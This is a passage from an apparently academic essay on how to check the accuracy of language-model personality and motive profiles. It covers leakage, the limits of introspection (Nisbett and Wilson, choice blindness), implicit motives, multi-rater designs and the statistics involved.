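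This result is slightly strange because the program was trained only to imitate self-reports, and a perfect imitation would have added nothing. Part of the gain may come from having two imperfect measurements of extraversion instead of one, since their errors partly cancel. The program's scores may also reflect how fluently students wrote in the chats or how much effort they put into answering, both of which tend to go with good grades whether or not a student is extraverted.

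*Understanding ourselves through AI* (Lubag, 2024) reports 1,444 participants, most of them young women at one university in the south-eastern United States. The chatbot's questions were not written to bring out personality, and the program had trouble telling some traits apart.

Sylvara and colleagues got less consistent results when they tested an employment-interview chatbot on 130 students and 88 workers. They checked whether a language model's score for each of the Big Five traits improved the prediction of six outcomes in each group, which makes 60 tests. Nine were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. The only improvement found in both groups came from using agreeableness to predict helpful behaviour at work, where the score explained an extra 4% of the differences among students and 8% among workers. The model's scores did not improve the prediction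 of job performance.

All six outcomes were self-reported, and none of the participants was applying for a real job. Someone who exaggerates their kindness in the interview will probably exaggerate it again on a form about how often they have helped new colleagues. *Beyond Scales and Essays* has a similar weakness. Chatbot scores improved predictions of health and job performance among its 189 participants, but the participants assessed both themselves. The subtitle of *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* reports lower predictive validity for chatbots, so not every study finds such gains.

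Official records make better outcomes to check against. Vazire and Mehl describe research on military recruits in which adding other people's ratings of personality disorders to self-ratings improved the prediction of early discharge. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* is the largest attempt to check a language model against such a record. Research assistants and admissions officers marked 3,131 short application essays for seven qualities, such as wanting to help others. The researchers trained models on these judgements, used them to score another 306,463 essays, and compared the scores with whether each applicant graduated from college within six years. Graduation is a recorded event rather than an opinion of the applicant's character, and the sample is hundreds of times larger than those in the chatbot studies.

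### When the text contains the answer

Leakage occurs when the text a model reads already gives away the outcome it is supposed to predict. If Ruth tells her assistant that her doctor has prescribed something for anxiety, a model that then "predicts" an anxiety diagnosis has shown only that it can pick up what she disclosed. The same is true when a student mentions academic probation before a program estimates their grades. Leakage can make a model appear very good at inferring traits when it would fail on anyone who hadn't mentioned the answer.

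Researchers can remove passages that reveal the outcome or use text written before it. Application essays, for example, are written before anyone knows whether the applicant will graduate. Earlier text doesn't solve the problem completely, because an essay may mention recent prizes, and people who have won prizes tend to do well later too.

Park and colleagues took unusual care to limit leakage, screening all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question and dropping 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. Even so, interviewees stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A simulation can reasonably infer this, but the inference requires no judgement of personality.

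A model's training data can also include the test itself. Peng and colleagues checked whether their twins showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option preselected for them. The twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the underlying model had been trained on descriptions of the classic one. Famous tests are therefore poor checks on language models, even when they work well with people.

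### Outcomes with many causes

If Ruth got divorced, that would be weak evidence for a profile that called her anxious, because the divorce might have more to do with her husband's temper, a job in another city or bad luck. Vazire and Mehl make the same point about hiring, firing and marriage, which also depend heavily on things outside the person.

Even a good profile may predict life outcomes only weakly. If neuroticism accounted for 5% of the differences in who gets divorced, a perfect measure of it would correlate with divorce at only .22, the square root of .05. If a model's scores correlated at .50 with real neuroticism, their correlation with divorce would be about .11, and a study would need more than 600 people to have a good chance of detecting it. A weak correlation with divorce therefore doesn't prove that a profile is wrong. Comparing it with how well self-reports and friends'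 ratings predict the same divorces would be more informative.

### One afternoon is a small sample

A record of someone's behaviour can be accurate and still misrepresent them. If an observer watches Ruth for one afternoon and she misses a deadline, the record is correct, but she may have had a migraine. Observing her on more days helps, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the gain in reliability, just as it does when more friends rate her.

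Suppose researchers log the share of tasks each employee finishes on time each day, and the shares for any two days correlate at .20 across employees. Suppose also that a model's conscientiousness scores would correlate at .40 with employees' true long-run punctuality.

| Days observed | Reliability of the record | Correlation the study would find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .18 |
| 4 | .50 | .28 |
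| 7 | .64 | .32 |
| 14 | .78 | .35 |
| 30 | .88 | .38 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but its measured accuracy is low with one day of data and reflects most of its true accuracy with two weeks. Averaging several sessions of the games in Park and colleagues' study should help in the same way.

The formula assumes that the days are interchangeable, but thirty days in a row under the same manager share his moods and the same busy season. The record therefore becomes a very reliable measure of how Ruth behaves under him. A researcher with a fixed budget may learn more from a few days each at work, at home and on holiday than from a month at the office. Extra days also can't capture behaviour that the instrument misses. Vazire and Mehl had to drop sleep and sport from their comparison because students were told to take the recorder off for both.

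### A good prediction under the wrong label

A score can predict an outcome without measuring the trait it is meant to measure. Suppose a model labels people anxious when their emails are long and apologetic, and those people take more sick leave over the next year. They may write such emails because their managers are harsh, and the harsh treatment may also make them ill. The score would then predict sick leave well because it tracks how harsh their managers are.

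A company that only wants to know how many temporary staff to hire can ignore the difference, but it matters to Ruth because she might want therapy if she is anxious and a new job if the trouble is her manager.

There is particular reason to doubt that current models' scores measure the traits they are named after. Copilot's scores for different traits tended to rise and fall together in Härtel's study, as did the model's scores in Sylvara and colleagues' chatbot interviews. If every score partly reflects a general impression that someone is capable, any of them might predict success at work, and chance would determine whether the one that did was labelled conscientiousness or openness.

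A researcher can test a label by finding cases where the rival explanations predict different things. For the apologetic emails, the researcher could look at people who change managers. If Ruth moves to a kinder manager and her emails stay long and her sick leave stays high, "anxious" looks more plausible. If her emails get shorter and her sick leave drops within a month, she was probably reacting to her old manager.

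## Checking inferences about motives

If Ruth kept writing long emails after she changed managers, that would point to something lasting in her, but it would not show what she wanted. A long enough record of behaviour can support or undermine the claim that she is conscientious, because that claim sums up what she does. The claim that she needs approval is about why she does it, and any number of redrafted emails would fit a wish for praise, a fear of mistakes or a fondness for good writing equally well.

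Friends can't see Ruth's motive for rewriting the email either, for the same reason that they are poor judges of private worry. Asking Ruth may not settle the question, because some well-known experiments suggest that people's reports of their own reasons are often wrong.

### Stockings, detergents and a drowned child

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

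In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pairs were meant to bring particular answers to mind, in this case the brand Tide. Across eight such tests, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

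Many of those students may have been right about why they named Tide. If 10% name it unprompted and 20% do so after learning the word pair, then about half of those who named it after learning the pair would have done so anyway, perhaps because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

People also attributed their reactions to causes that had no detectable effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib, and they were just as moved as the others. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact.

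Nisbett and Wilson think that people in these studies were judging which causes sounded plausible, rather than observing their own minds. Their best evidence is that outsiders who had only read about the experiments made much the same mistakes as the participants. On this view, people give the right reason when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Ruth says she rewrites her emails because her manager is picky. That is a very plausible cause, so she might give it whether or not it was the real one.

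The paper also reviews experiments more closely related to motives. In one, people with a fear of snakes heard what they took to be their own heartbeat, which stayed calm while they looked at pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but did not describe themselves as any less afraid. In most of the experiments, behaviour changed but self-description did not. Only two reported how well people's accounts of their motives matched their behaviour, and both found no correlation. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other researchers for the missing figures. Three still had the data, and the correlations in their data were also close to zero.

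### Explaining a choice one did not make

In the stocking study, nobody can tell which individuals were wrong, because some people would have picked the right-most pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

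Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when switches they mentioned in an interview afterwards are included. They were no more likely to notice a switch when the two faces looked very different than when they looked similar. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

Most people then explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some were certainly false, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. Others fitted the original choice but not the switched photograph, as when a person praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the new photograph. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) tested another 80 people, who caught 27.5% of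 the switches.

The experiment shows that fluency and confidence are poor evidence that an explanation is true, though it doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. If an assistant tells Ruth that she is driven by a need for approval, she may find reasons to support that claim, much as participants did for the photograph the experimenter handed them.

### Objections to the experiments

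Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the stocking shoppers were right to deny that position had influenced them. Shoppers tend to look at items from left to right. If they prefer each pair that is no worse than the one before, they will choose the right-most of several identical pairs, even though they are comparing quality throughout. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where nobody would say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced her.

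This explanation leaves it unclear why the shoppers didn't mention the rule. In a commentary published with Newell and Shanks' review, a philosopher suggests that the study encouraged people to make something up, since they had no good reason to prefer any pair. Concluding from this that people don't know their own reasons would be like judging their colour vision by testing it in the dark. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that they were bad at choosing them, and that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

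*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. This distinction helps with the stockings example but not much with Ruth's case, because the dispute is partly about whether a wish for praise is something she feels as she edits or a background cause she never notices.

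A simpler possible explanation for the choice-blindness results is that people notice the switch but keep quiet. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this by measuring the pupils of 64 people as they chose between pictures on a screen. Pupils widen with surprise, and they widened on switched trials whether or not the person reported a switch. Participants also often identified switches later that they had not mentioned at the time. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less competent, which also suggests that politeness or trust keeps some of them silent.

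People who notice a switch but don't mention it probably don't account for all the unreported switches. A person's pupils can react to something the person hasn't consciously noticed, and few participants in the pupil study had usable data for switches they never reported. In a Lund University thesis, Vogel found that people still missed false feedback when told to look for it.

Better questions can help. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment but added an interview after some choices. With the photograph face down, an interviewer helped the person recall what they had seen and felt while choosing, and steered them away from general justifications. People then caught 80% of the switches, while without the interview they did about as badly as in the original study. But describing a face at length also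 makes it easier to remember, so they may have caught more switches because they remembered the photograph better, without knowing any better why they had preferred it.

The strongest evidence that people can know their reasons comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine features such as size or quality of the plot. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. The correlation between each person's stated and actual weights averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 for films. When asked to predict the correlation for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed .44 on average.

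Part of that agreement could come from common sense about what anyone wants from a home, so the researchers paid observers to work out each person's weights from that person's choices. Observers did fairly well, but the people who made the choices did better, by .17 for homes and .25 for films. Nisbett and Wilson therefore overstated their claim that people explain themselves no better than outsiders can.

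Accuracy varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate, so asking Ruth how well she knows herself wouldn't help much. Explaining her motives is also harder than explaining a choice of home from a table of nine features. Few people mind admitting what they want in a home, but Morris and colleagues warn that people may not want to know, or to admit, what drives their social choices.

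### Motives scored from stories

People may misreport their motives out of vanity, but even an honest person could not report motives that are inaccessible to them. In their 2004 review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn consider it more common for people to lack access to parts of their own minds than to repress what they find there.

David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger set out a theory of two kinds of motive in *How Do Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives Differ?* (1989). Self-attributed motives are those that people say they have, usually on a questionnaire. Implicit motives are wants that people may not recognise in themselves, and psychologists usually infer them from stories that people make up. A person looks at an ambiguous picture, such as two people at a desk, and writes a short story about it. Trained coders then count the sentences in which a character wants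 to do something well (achievement), be close to others (affiliation) or have an effect on them (power). Someone who keeps writing about friendship gets a high score for affiliation, whatever they say about themselves.

According to the theory, implicit motives grow out of early emotional experience and show in what people do spontaneously over long periods, while self-attributed motives depend more on what people have learned to value and show in deliberate choices, especially when someone is asking or watching. For example, a woman who scores low on achievement in her stories but describes herself as ambitious would be likely to volunteer for a difficult project in a meeting, and less likely to keep working on it in the evenings for pleasure.

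*Meta-Analytic Evidence of Low Convergence Between Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Needs for Achievement, Affiliation, and Power* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) pooled studies that had measured both implicit and explicit motives. The average correlation between the two was about .13, and for power it was close to zero. At the average correlation, someone comparing two people's stories could correctly guess which of them claims the stronger motive about 54% of the time.

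A low correlation might mean only that one of the measures is bad, so it matters whether each predicts anything. William Spangler's *Validity of Questionnaire and TAT Measures of Need for Achievement* (1992) examines this for achievement across 105 research articles. (The TAT, or Thematic Apperception Test, is the oldest set of pictures.) Both measures predicted outcomes, and the stories did so somewhat better on average. Stories worked best for outcomes such as career success when the work itself was challenging, while questionnaires worked best when other people encouraged achievement. This pattern fits the theory, though both measures had modest average correlations with outcomes.

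If the theory is right, Ruth's denial and the model's claim could both be correct, because she may want approval without seeing herself as someone who needs it. A questionnaire would then support her denial, while a set of stories might support the model's claim. "Driven by a need for approval" is therefore too vague to check until someone says which kind of motive it means. Approval is also not one of the three standard motives. The closest is affiliation, which is about wanting company rather than praise.

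### Are the stories reliable?

The usual complaint about picture stories is that a person's score on one picture barely predicts their score on the next. Doris Entwisle made this case in *To Dispel Fantasies About Fantasy-Based Measures of Achievement Motivation* (1972). If scores on any two pictures correlate at .10, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a total over six pictures a reliability of only .40. Such a total could not correlate above .63 with anything and would be a very weak basis for a statement about one person.

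Defenders reply that motives should not behave like questionnaire items, so inconsistency from one story to the next is normal. A hungry person is less interested in food after eating, and someone who has just written a story full of ambition may likewise turn to another subject. This argument has some merit, but it is a little too convenient because it lets defenders treat a bad result as an expected one.

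A better answer is that people who write stories for a second time often assume they should think of something new. In *Power Motive Reliability as a Function of Retest Instructions* (1977), David Winter and Abigail Stewart told some participants not to worry about whether their stories resembled the earlier ones, and these participants' scores became considerably more stable. Spangler's results also count in favour of the stories, because scores that were pure noise would not predict anything.

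Unreliability can't fully explain the weak correlation between motive scores from stories and from questionnaires either. If the reliability were .40 for the stories and .80 for the questionnaire, an observed correlation of .13 would correspond to a true one of about .23, which is still far too low for two measures of the same thing.

### Models that score the stories

Coding stories by hand is slow and requires long training, so language models are an obvious substitute. *Automatic Implicit Motive Codings Are at Least as Accurate as Humans' and 99% Faster* (Nilsson, Runge and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on about 85,000 hand-coded sentences. On stories held back from training, the models' agreement with human coders ranged from .85 to .89 for the three motives, where 1 is perfect. New coders then reviewed sentences on which a model and the original coder strongly disagreed,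 and they agreed with the model 85% of the time.

Siefert, Dauphin and colleagues (2026), in *From free association to free parameters*, did something similar, using five small open models to score how warm or hostile the relationships in a story were and how deeply the characters cared about each other. The stories came mostly from the same kind of test, although these scales don't measure achievement, affiliation or power. After training on almost 1,600 stories for each scale, the models' averaged ratings agreed with those of expert psychologists at .91 for warmth and .84 for depth.

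Before that training, the same models reached only .69 and .33, even with a summary of the scoring rules in their instructions. A general-purpose assistant that has read about a coding manual may therefore apply it badly, although these models were far smaller than the ones people chat with. Siefert and colleagues cite earlier work in which large commercial models agreed well with experts when given detailed instructions.

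High agreement with trained coders shows that a model can apply the coding manual, but not that the writer has the motive. If the manual wrongly counted every mention of a handshake as a desire for friendship, a model could copy that error and still score 1.00 for agreement. The stories themselves are also a limitation, because people don't always write consistently and even perfect coding can't correct that.

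Ruth's assistant has an extra problem because it works from her emails rather than from stories about pictures. Everyone who takes the picture test sees the same pictures, so differences between their stories reflect something about the writers. What Ruth writes in an email also depends on her manager, her deadlines or her landlord. A model trained on stories might count "I hope this is what you wanted" as a wish for closeness, when in an email it is mostly good manners.

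### Experiments that assign the motive

Researchers can sometimes avoid the criterion problem by creating the motive themselves. For *The Projective Expression of Needs* (1948), John Atkinson and McClelland had sailors write picture stories after 1, 4 or 16 hours without food. Those who had fasted longer wrote more about lacking food and trying to get it. The researchers knew when the sailors had last eaten, so they didn't have to ask them how hungry they were or trust a coder's opinion.

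Psychologists later developed coding manuals in much the same way. They aroused a motive in one group but not in another, then looked for differences between the groups' stories. This gives the manuals better support than agreement between coders could. Nilsson and colleagues also ran their models on stories from two classic experiments of this kind and reproduced the original results, which is more persuasive evidence than their agreement figures.

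Researchers can also use payments to assign a motive. Suppose 200 people each write a stranger a message about which of two boxes contains a prize. A coin toss decides whether each writer earns a bonus if the stranger opens the right box or the wrong one. A model then reads the messages, without seeing the payments or the boxes, and predicts which writers had a reason to mislead. Guessing would get about 100 right, and would get 115 or more right only about 2% of the time. Because the coin toss assigns the motive, the two groups should not differ systematically in honesty, education or writing style.

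The coin toss determines a person's incentive, but not necessarily their motive. Some people will tell the truth even when it costs them the bonus, and others will just want to finish quickly and won't care about honesty or the bonus. A researcher should therefore also check whether the messages pointed to the wrong box. Otherwise the model would be marked wrong for correctly recognising an honest person who had been offered a bonus to lie.

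The closest tests of language models measure how well they detect lies. In *Verbal Lie Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte, Russo and colleagues trained a small Google model to separate truthful from deceptive statements about opinions, memories and plans. It did well on the kinds of statement it had trained on, but when they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, it did about as well as chance. It had apparently learned how people lie about a particular subject, which is much less useful than recognising an intention to deceive.

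*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), by Wu, Liu and colleagues, tested how far models trust a speaker when they have information about the speaker's incentives. In simple experiments, the models discounted biased advice much as people do, but they did so less sensibly with realistic advertisements. Adjusting trust in a salesman because he is known to earn commission is a useful skill, but it is easier than working out from his words alone that he earns it.

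Passing every test of this kind would show only that a model can detect a motive induced for an afternoon. A need for approval that has lasted forty years may leave different traces, or be so constant that there is no period without it for comparison. Experimenters can't randomly assign Ruth to grow up with or without such a need, but they can change what a motive would lead her to do.

### Testing Ruth's need for approval

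An observer should write down the rival predictions before watching Ruth, because almost anything she does can look like a need for approval afterwards. The observer could say that she redrafted an email because she wanted praise, or that she sent it at once because she wanted to seem efficient.

| What Ruth is writing | She wants approval | She fears a costly mistake | She likes good writing |
|---|---|---|---|
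| An email to her picky manager | Many drafts | Many drafts | Many drafts |
| A tax form that only a computer will read | Few | Many | Few |
| A card to an old teacher she admires | Many | Few | Many |
| A diary that nobody will read | Few | Few | Many |

Most of the assistant's evidence comes from the first row, which is useless for choosing between the explanations. The teacher is a good test because she has no influence on Ruth's career, so someone who wants praise only because it leads to promotion would not put much effort into the card. The tax form and the diary then help to distinguish a desire for approval from fear and from a taste for good prose. An observer could count the drafts in the software's version history without asking Ruth.

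A small experiment could go further. Suppose Ruth agrees to flip a coin before writing each of 40 emails to her manager, to determine whether a colleague will check the facts before she sends it. If she mainly fears mistakes, she should write fewer drafts when she knows someone will catch them. If she mainly wants approval, the check should make little difference, since her manager will still judge her by the email. With about 20 emails in each group, and draft counts that typically vary by about 1.5 around their average, the experiment could detect a drop of roughly one draft. A smaller difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

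Ruth would know that she was in a study, and a person who needs approval may try to please the researcher, so it would help not to tell her which result supports which explanation. Her edits between drafts are also informative. Someone afraid of mistakes should mostly correct dates and figures, while someone who wants to be liked should spend more time on the greeting and the tone.

Ruth's colleagues should take part too, because most people like praise. If everyone in the office writes six drafts of a card to an admired teacher, Ruth's six drafts don't distinguish her from the others. But if she writes six and her colleagues write two, and she writes no more drafts of the tax form or the diary than they do, the assistant's claim becomes much more believable. If she takes the most trouble over the tax form, her own explanation looks better.

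## Combining several imperfect checks in one study

One claim about Ruth could be tested with forty emails and a coin. To find out whether her assistant's profiles are accurate in general, a researcher needs many people, several traits and a criterion to compare the profiles with. Every criterion so far has had a serious fault, but using several together helps if their faults are different.

### Traits by methods

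The classic design comes from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). A researcher measures several traits by several methods and correlates every score with every other. Scores for the same trait from different methods should agree, and should agree more closely than scores for different traits from the same method. Otherwise the scores depend more on the method than on the trait.

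In this invented example, a model and a group of friends rate the same people on two traits.

| | Model: conscientious | Model: stable | Friends: conscientious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: stable | .70 | | |
| Friends: conscientious | .25 | .22 | |
| Friends: stable | .20 | .24 | .30 |

The .25 correlation between the model's and the friends' conscientiousness scores is weak evidence that the model can detect conscientiousness specifically, because the model's stability scores predict the friends' conscientiousness ratings almost as well (.22). The model's own two scores correlate at .70. Some of that overlap may be real, since the friends' ratings of the two traits also correlate, at .30, but most of it probably reflects a general good impression that raises both scores. If the researcher subtracts each person's stability score from their conscientiousness score, the model's differences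 correlate with the friends' differences at only .08. The model's scores match the friends' ratings a little on who comes across well, but hardly at all on whether Ruth is more conscientious than she is calm.

Copilot's scores for different traits of LinkedIn users correlated in this way, as did the scores from chatbot interviews, but the same happens when people rate each other. Campbell and Fiske reprint data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, in which schoolchildren judged one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. Ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78, while ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only .10 to .16. The test may have been useless, but the ratings clearly reflected a general opinion of each child. Campbell and Fiske thought such results typical of their field, so a language model that fails this comparison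 is not unusually bad.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, updated the method by correcting the correlations for measurement error and adding significance tests. They also argue that a difference between methods may be worth studying in its own right. If Ruth sounds anxious when she writes to her assistant and calm at dinner with Paul, the assistant and Paul may each be right about the setting they know.

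### Three sources and one assumption

With three sources, a researcher can estimate how accurate each one is without trusting any of them. Suppose that, for conscientiousness, the model's scores correlate at .30 with self-reports and .25 with informants' ratings, and that self-reports and informants' ratings correlate at .45. Call a source's correlation with the real trait its validity. If the trait is the only thing two sources have in common, their correlation equals the product of their validities. That gives three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for each source is the square root of its two correlations multiplied together and divided by the third:

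model: √(.30 × .25 / .45) = .41

self: √(.30 × .45 / .25) = .73

informant: √(.25 × .45 / .30) = .61

So if no two sources share any error, Ruth is the most accurate source, Paul is second and the model is a distant third. But Ruth's self-image may bias both her messages and her questionnaire, the model and Paul may share a stereotype, and Paul may believe Ruth's account of herself. If one of these shared errors adds .10 to the correlation between two sources, the researcher subtracts .10 from that correlation and solves the equations again. The table shows the results.

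| Assumption | Model | Self | Informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error | .41 | .73 | .61 |
| .10 shared by model and self | .33 | .60 | .75 |
| .10 shared by model and informant | .32 | .95 | .47 |
| .10 shared by self and informant | .46 | .65 | .54 |

In the second row, the informant is more accurate than the self-report. In the third, Ruth is almost perfectly accurate. All four rows fit the observed correlations perfectly, so the data can't show which is right, and choosing between Ruth and Paul requires an assumption about their errors. An error shared by all three sources would be a worse problem, because the calculation would count it as part of the trait.

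Chance can also change the order. With 200 people, the .25 has a margin of error of about ±.13. If it had been .32, the informant would have ranked higher (.69 to .65) even with no shared error.

A fourth source makes the assumption partly testable, because four sources give six correlations and only four unknowns. Suppose the researcher adds a record of deadlines whose validity is .50. If the first row is right, the record should correlate at .37 with self-reports and .31 with informants' ratings. If the second row is right, the correlations should be about .30 and .38. This test requires the record's errors to be independent of the other sources' errors. Campbell and Fiske point out that independence is a matter of degree, so a computer log is a better fourth source than another questionnaire, which would share more of its errors with the self-reports.

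### Correcting for unreliability

Random error makes correlations too low, as shared error makes them too high. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

If a model's scores correlate at .28 with a questionnaire, and the reliabilities are .90 and .60, the corrected correlation is .28 / √.54, or .38. This estimates how strongly the two would correlate if neither contained random error. The uncorrected .28 is the relevant number for judging the model's score for Ruth, because her score does contain random error.

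The choice of reliability estimate matters a great deal for models. A model that reads the same messages twice may give nearly identical scores, which suggests a reliability close to 1. If it reads Ruth's odd weeks and then her even weeks, its scores might correlate at only .50, and the corrected figure would rise to .51. The comparison across weeks is fairer for a claim about a lasting trait, but a researcher who chooses the estimate afterwards can pick the one that gives the more flattering answer. The correction also enlarges shared error, along with everything else, instead of removing it.

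*Most People's Life Satisfaction Matches Their Personality Traits* (Mõttus, Realo and colleagues, 2024) uses two raters to deal with both kinds of error. In the main sample, 20,886 Estonians described themselves, and one informant described each of them. The researchers correlated one person's rating of a trait with the other person's rating of life satisfaction, in both directions, so that no single rater's bias could produce the result. They then corrected for how well the two raters agreed on the trait and on life satisfaction.

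For emotional stability, the two cross-rater correlations with satisfaction were .28 and .21. The raters agreed at .56 on stability and .48 on satisfaction. The estimate is therefore

√((.28 × .21) / (.56 × .48)) = .47

Self-reports alone gave .34. For agreeableness, the estimate was lower than in self-reports (.04 compared with .11), perhaps because people who describe themselves favourably do so on every question. All five traits together had an estimated correlation of .79 with satisfaction, compared with .64 from self-reports alone.

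Mõttus and colleagues state their main assumption, that the two raters share no bias. Over half of the informants were partners or spouses, though, and a contented couple might well see each other as both calm and satisfied. The results may therefore still be biased, but they are much harder to explain by one person's vanity than a correlation between two questionnaires filled in by the same person. The method would be far less convincing if a model replaced the informant, because the model reads the person's own words.

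### Trait, reputation and identity

Samuel McAbee and Brian Connelly's trait-reputation-identity model (2016) combines a person's self-ratings with ratings from at least two informants. Wihler, Blickle and colleagues explain in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations* (2022) that the model divides these ratings into four parts: what everyone agrees on (trait), what only the person believes (identity), what the informants agree on but the person does not see (reputation), and what is peculiar to one informant. If Ruth and all her friends call her reliable, that is trait. If only Ruth thinks she is inventive, that is identity. If her friends all find her touchy but she doesn't see it, that is reputation.

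The researcher should treat the model's score as an outside measure and correlate it with each part. The model should not be counted as another informant, because anything its score shared with the friends' ratings would then help define reputation.

The division matters because many personality scales contain about as much method-specific variation as trait variation, as *Age differences in personality traits and social desirability* reports. Suppose that, ignoring noise, half the variance in self-ratings comes from the trait and half from identity. A model whose scores correlate at .35 with self-ratings might then correlate at .50 with the trait and not at all with identity, or the reverse. In the second case, it has learned only how people like to see themselves. Self-ratings cannot distinguish these cases, but ratings from several informants could.

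The best-known application is *A Multirater Perspective on Personality and Performance* (Connelly, McAbee and colleagues, 2022), a study of 422 cadets at a South Korean military academy. Three fellow cadets rated each one, according to the University of Toronto's *Reputation is key to predicting performance*. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, reputation was the main predictor of grades, job performance and helpful conduct, and identity was mostly unrelated to them. Wihler and colleagues counted 20 comparisons, in which reputation was related to the outcomes 13 times and the shared trait was related to them four times.

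But fellow cadets see one another perform every day, so their shared opinion of a cadet may partly reflect how well that cadet is doing. Connelly notes that workplace peers judge behaviour in only one setting.

Wihler and colleagues applied the same idea to 571 employees, each rated by two coworkers, and also divided the job performance ratings this way. The three raters' shared view of a person's extraversion correlated at .69 with their shared view of how that person led and persuaded others. For conscientiousness and dedication to the job, the correlation was .32, with a plausible range from −.01 to .64. The same three people rated both personality and performance, so a general liking for someone could raise both ratings.

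The label "trait" is also a problem in these results, because the part meant to capture what everyone agrees on mostly reflected the coworkers' view in one analysis and the employees' own view in the other. For agreeableness, the trait part was tied closely to the coworkers' ratings (.63 to .91) and loosely to the employees' own (.23 to .39). For social potency, the assertive side of extraversion, it was tied loosely to the coworkers' ratings (.30 to .40) and closely to the employees' own (.70 to .81). Each sample had only about 100 employees, which is few for such a complicated analysis. Marsh and colleagues warn that a related family of statistical models often fails to produce a usable solution, even with simulated data built to suit it.

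*What is the moral person like* (2024) compares ratings of people's morality with how much they gave away in a laboratory game. People whom everyone agreed to be moral gave away more. People who privately thought themselves more moral endorsed moral principles more strongly, but that endorsement is also a self-description.

Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues (2025), in *What defines Traits, Reputations, and Identity*, used data from 1,142 people and about 3,000 informants to examine which questionnaire items fall into which part. In the European Journal of Personality's *Interview with Anne Wiedenroth*, the lead researcher says that people and their informants agreed more about visible behaviour and about feelings, such as often being sad, while views about a person's own thinking were more private. Ruth's friends may therefore know more about her worrying than one would expect of something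 so internal. Very few items were mainly about what people want, so the study provides little evidence about a need for approval.

### Testing whether the model adds anything

A model can be valid and still be useless to someone who has already asked Ruth's friends. A researcher can work out its incremental validity from three correlations. With two predictors, the share of the outcome that they explain together is

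*R*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²)

where *a* and *b* are their correlations with the outcome and *c* is their correlation with each other. Suppose informants' ratings correlate at .30 with a year's record of deadlines, the model's scores correlate at .20 with it, and the two correlate at .25. Informants alone explain 9.0% of the differences in punctuality, and adding the model raises this to 10.7%. A study would need about 420 people to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a gain.

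Adding a predictor never worsens the fit among the people used to calculate it, so the researcher should measure the gain on other people. More information sometimes makes predictions worse. In a 1940s study of trainee clinical psychologists described in *Psychology 405* (Revelle, 2025), assessors who had interviewed the candidates predicted their success slightly less well than later assessors who saw only the paperwork. In the same project, measures of ability, interests and temperament each correlated with performance at about .20 to .25, and at .4 to .5 when combined.

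### How many people a study needs

Many disputes about models are about small differences, such as whether a model predicts deadlines with a correlation of .20 and a friend with a correlation of .30. To calculate how many people a study needs to detect this difference, a researcher first converts each correlation with Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which makes the margin of error nearly the same whatever the size of the correlation. The values become .203 and .310, a difference of .107.

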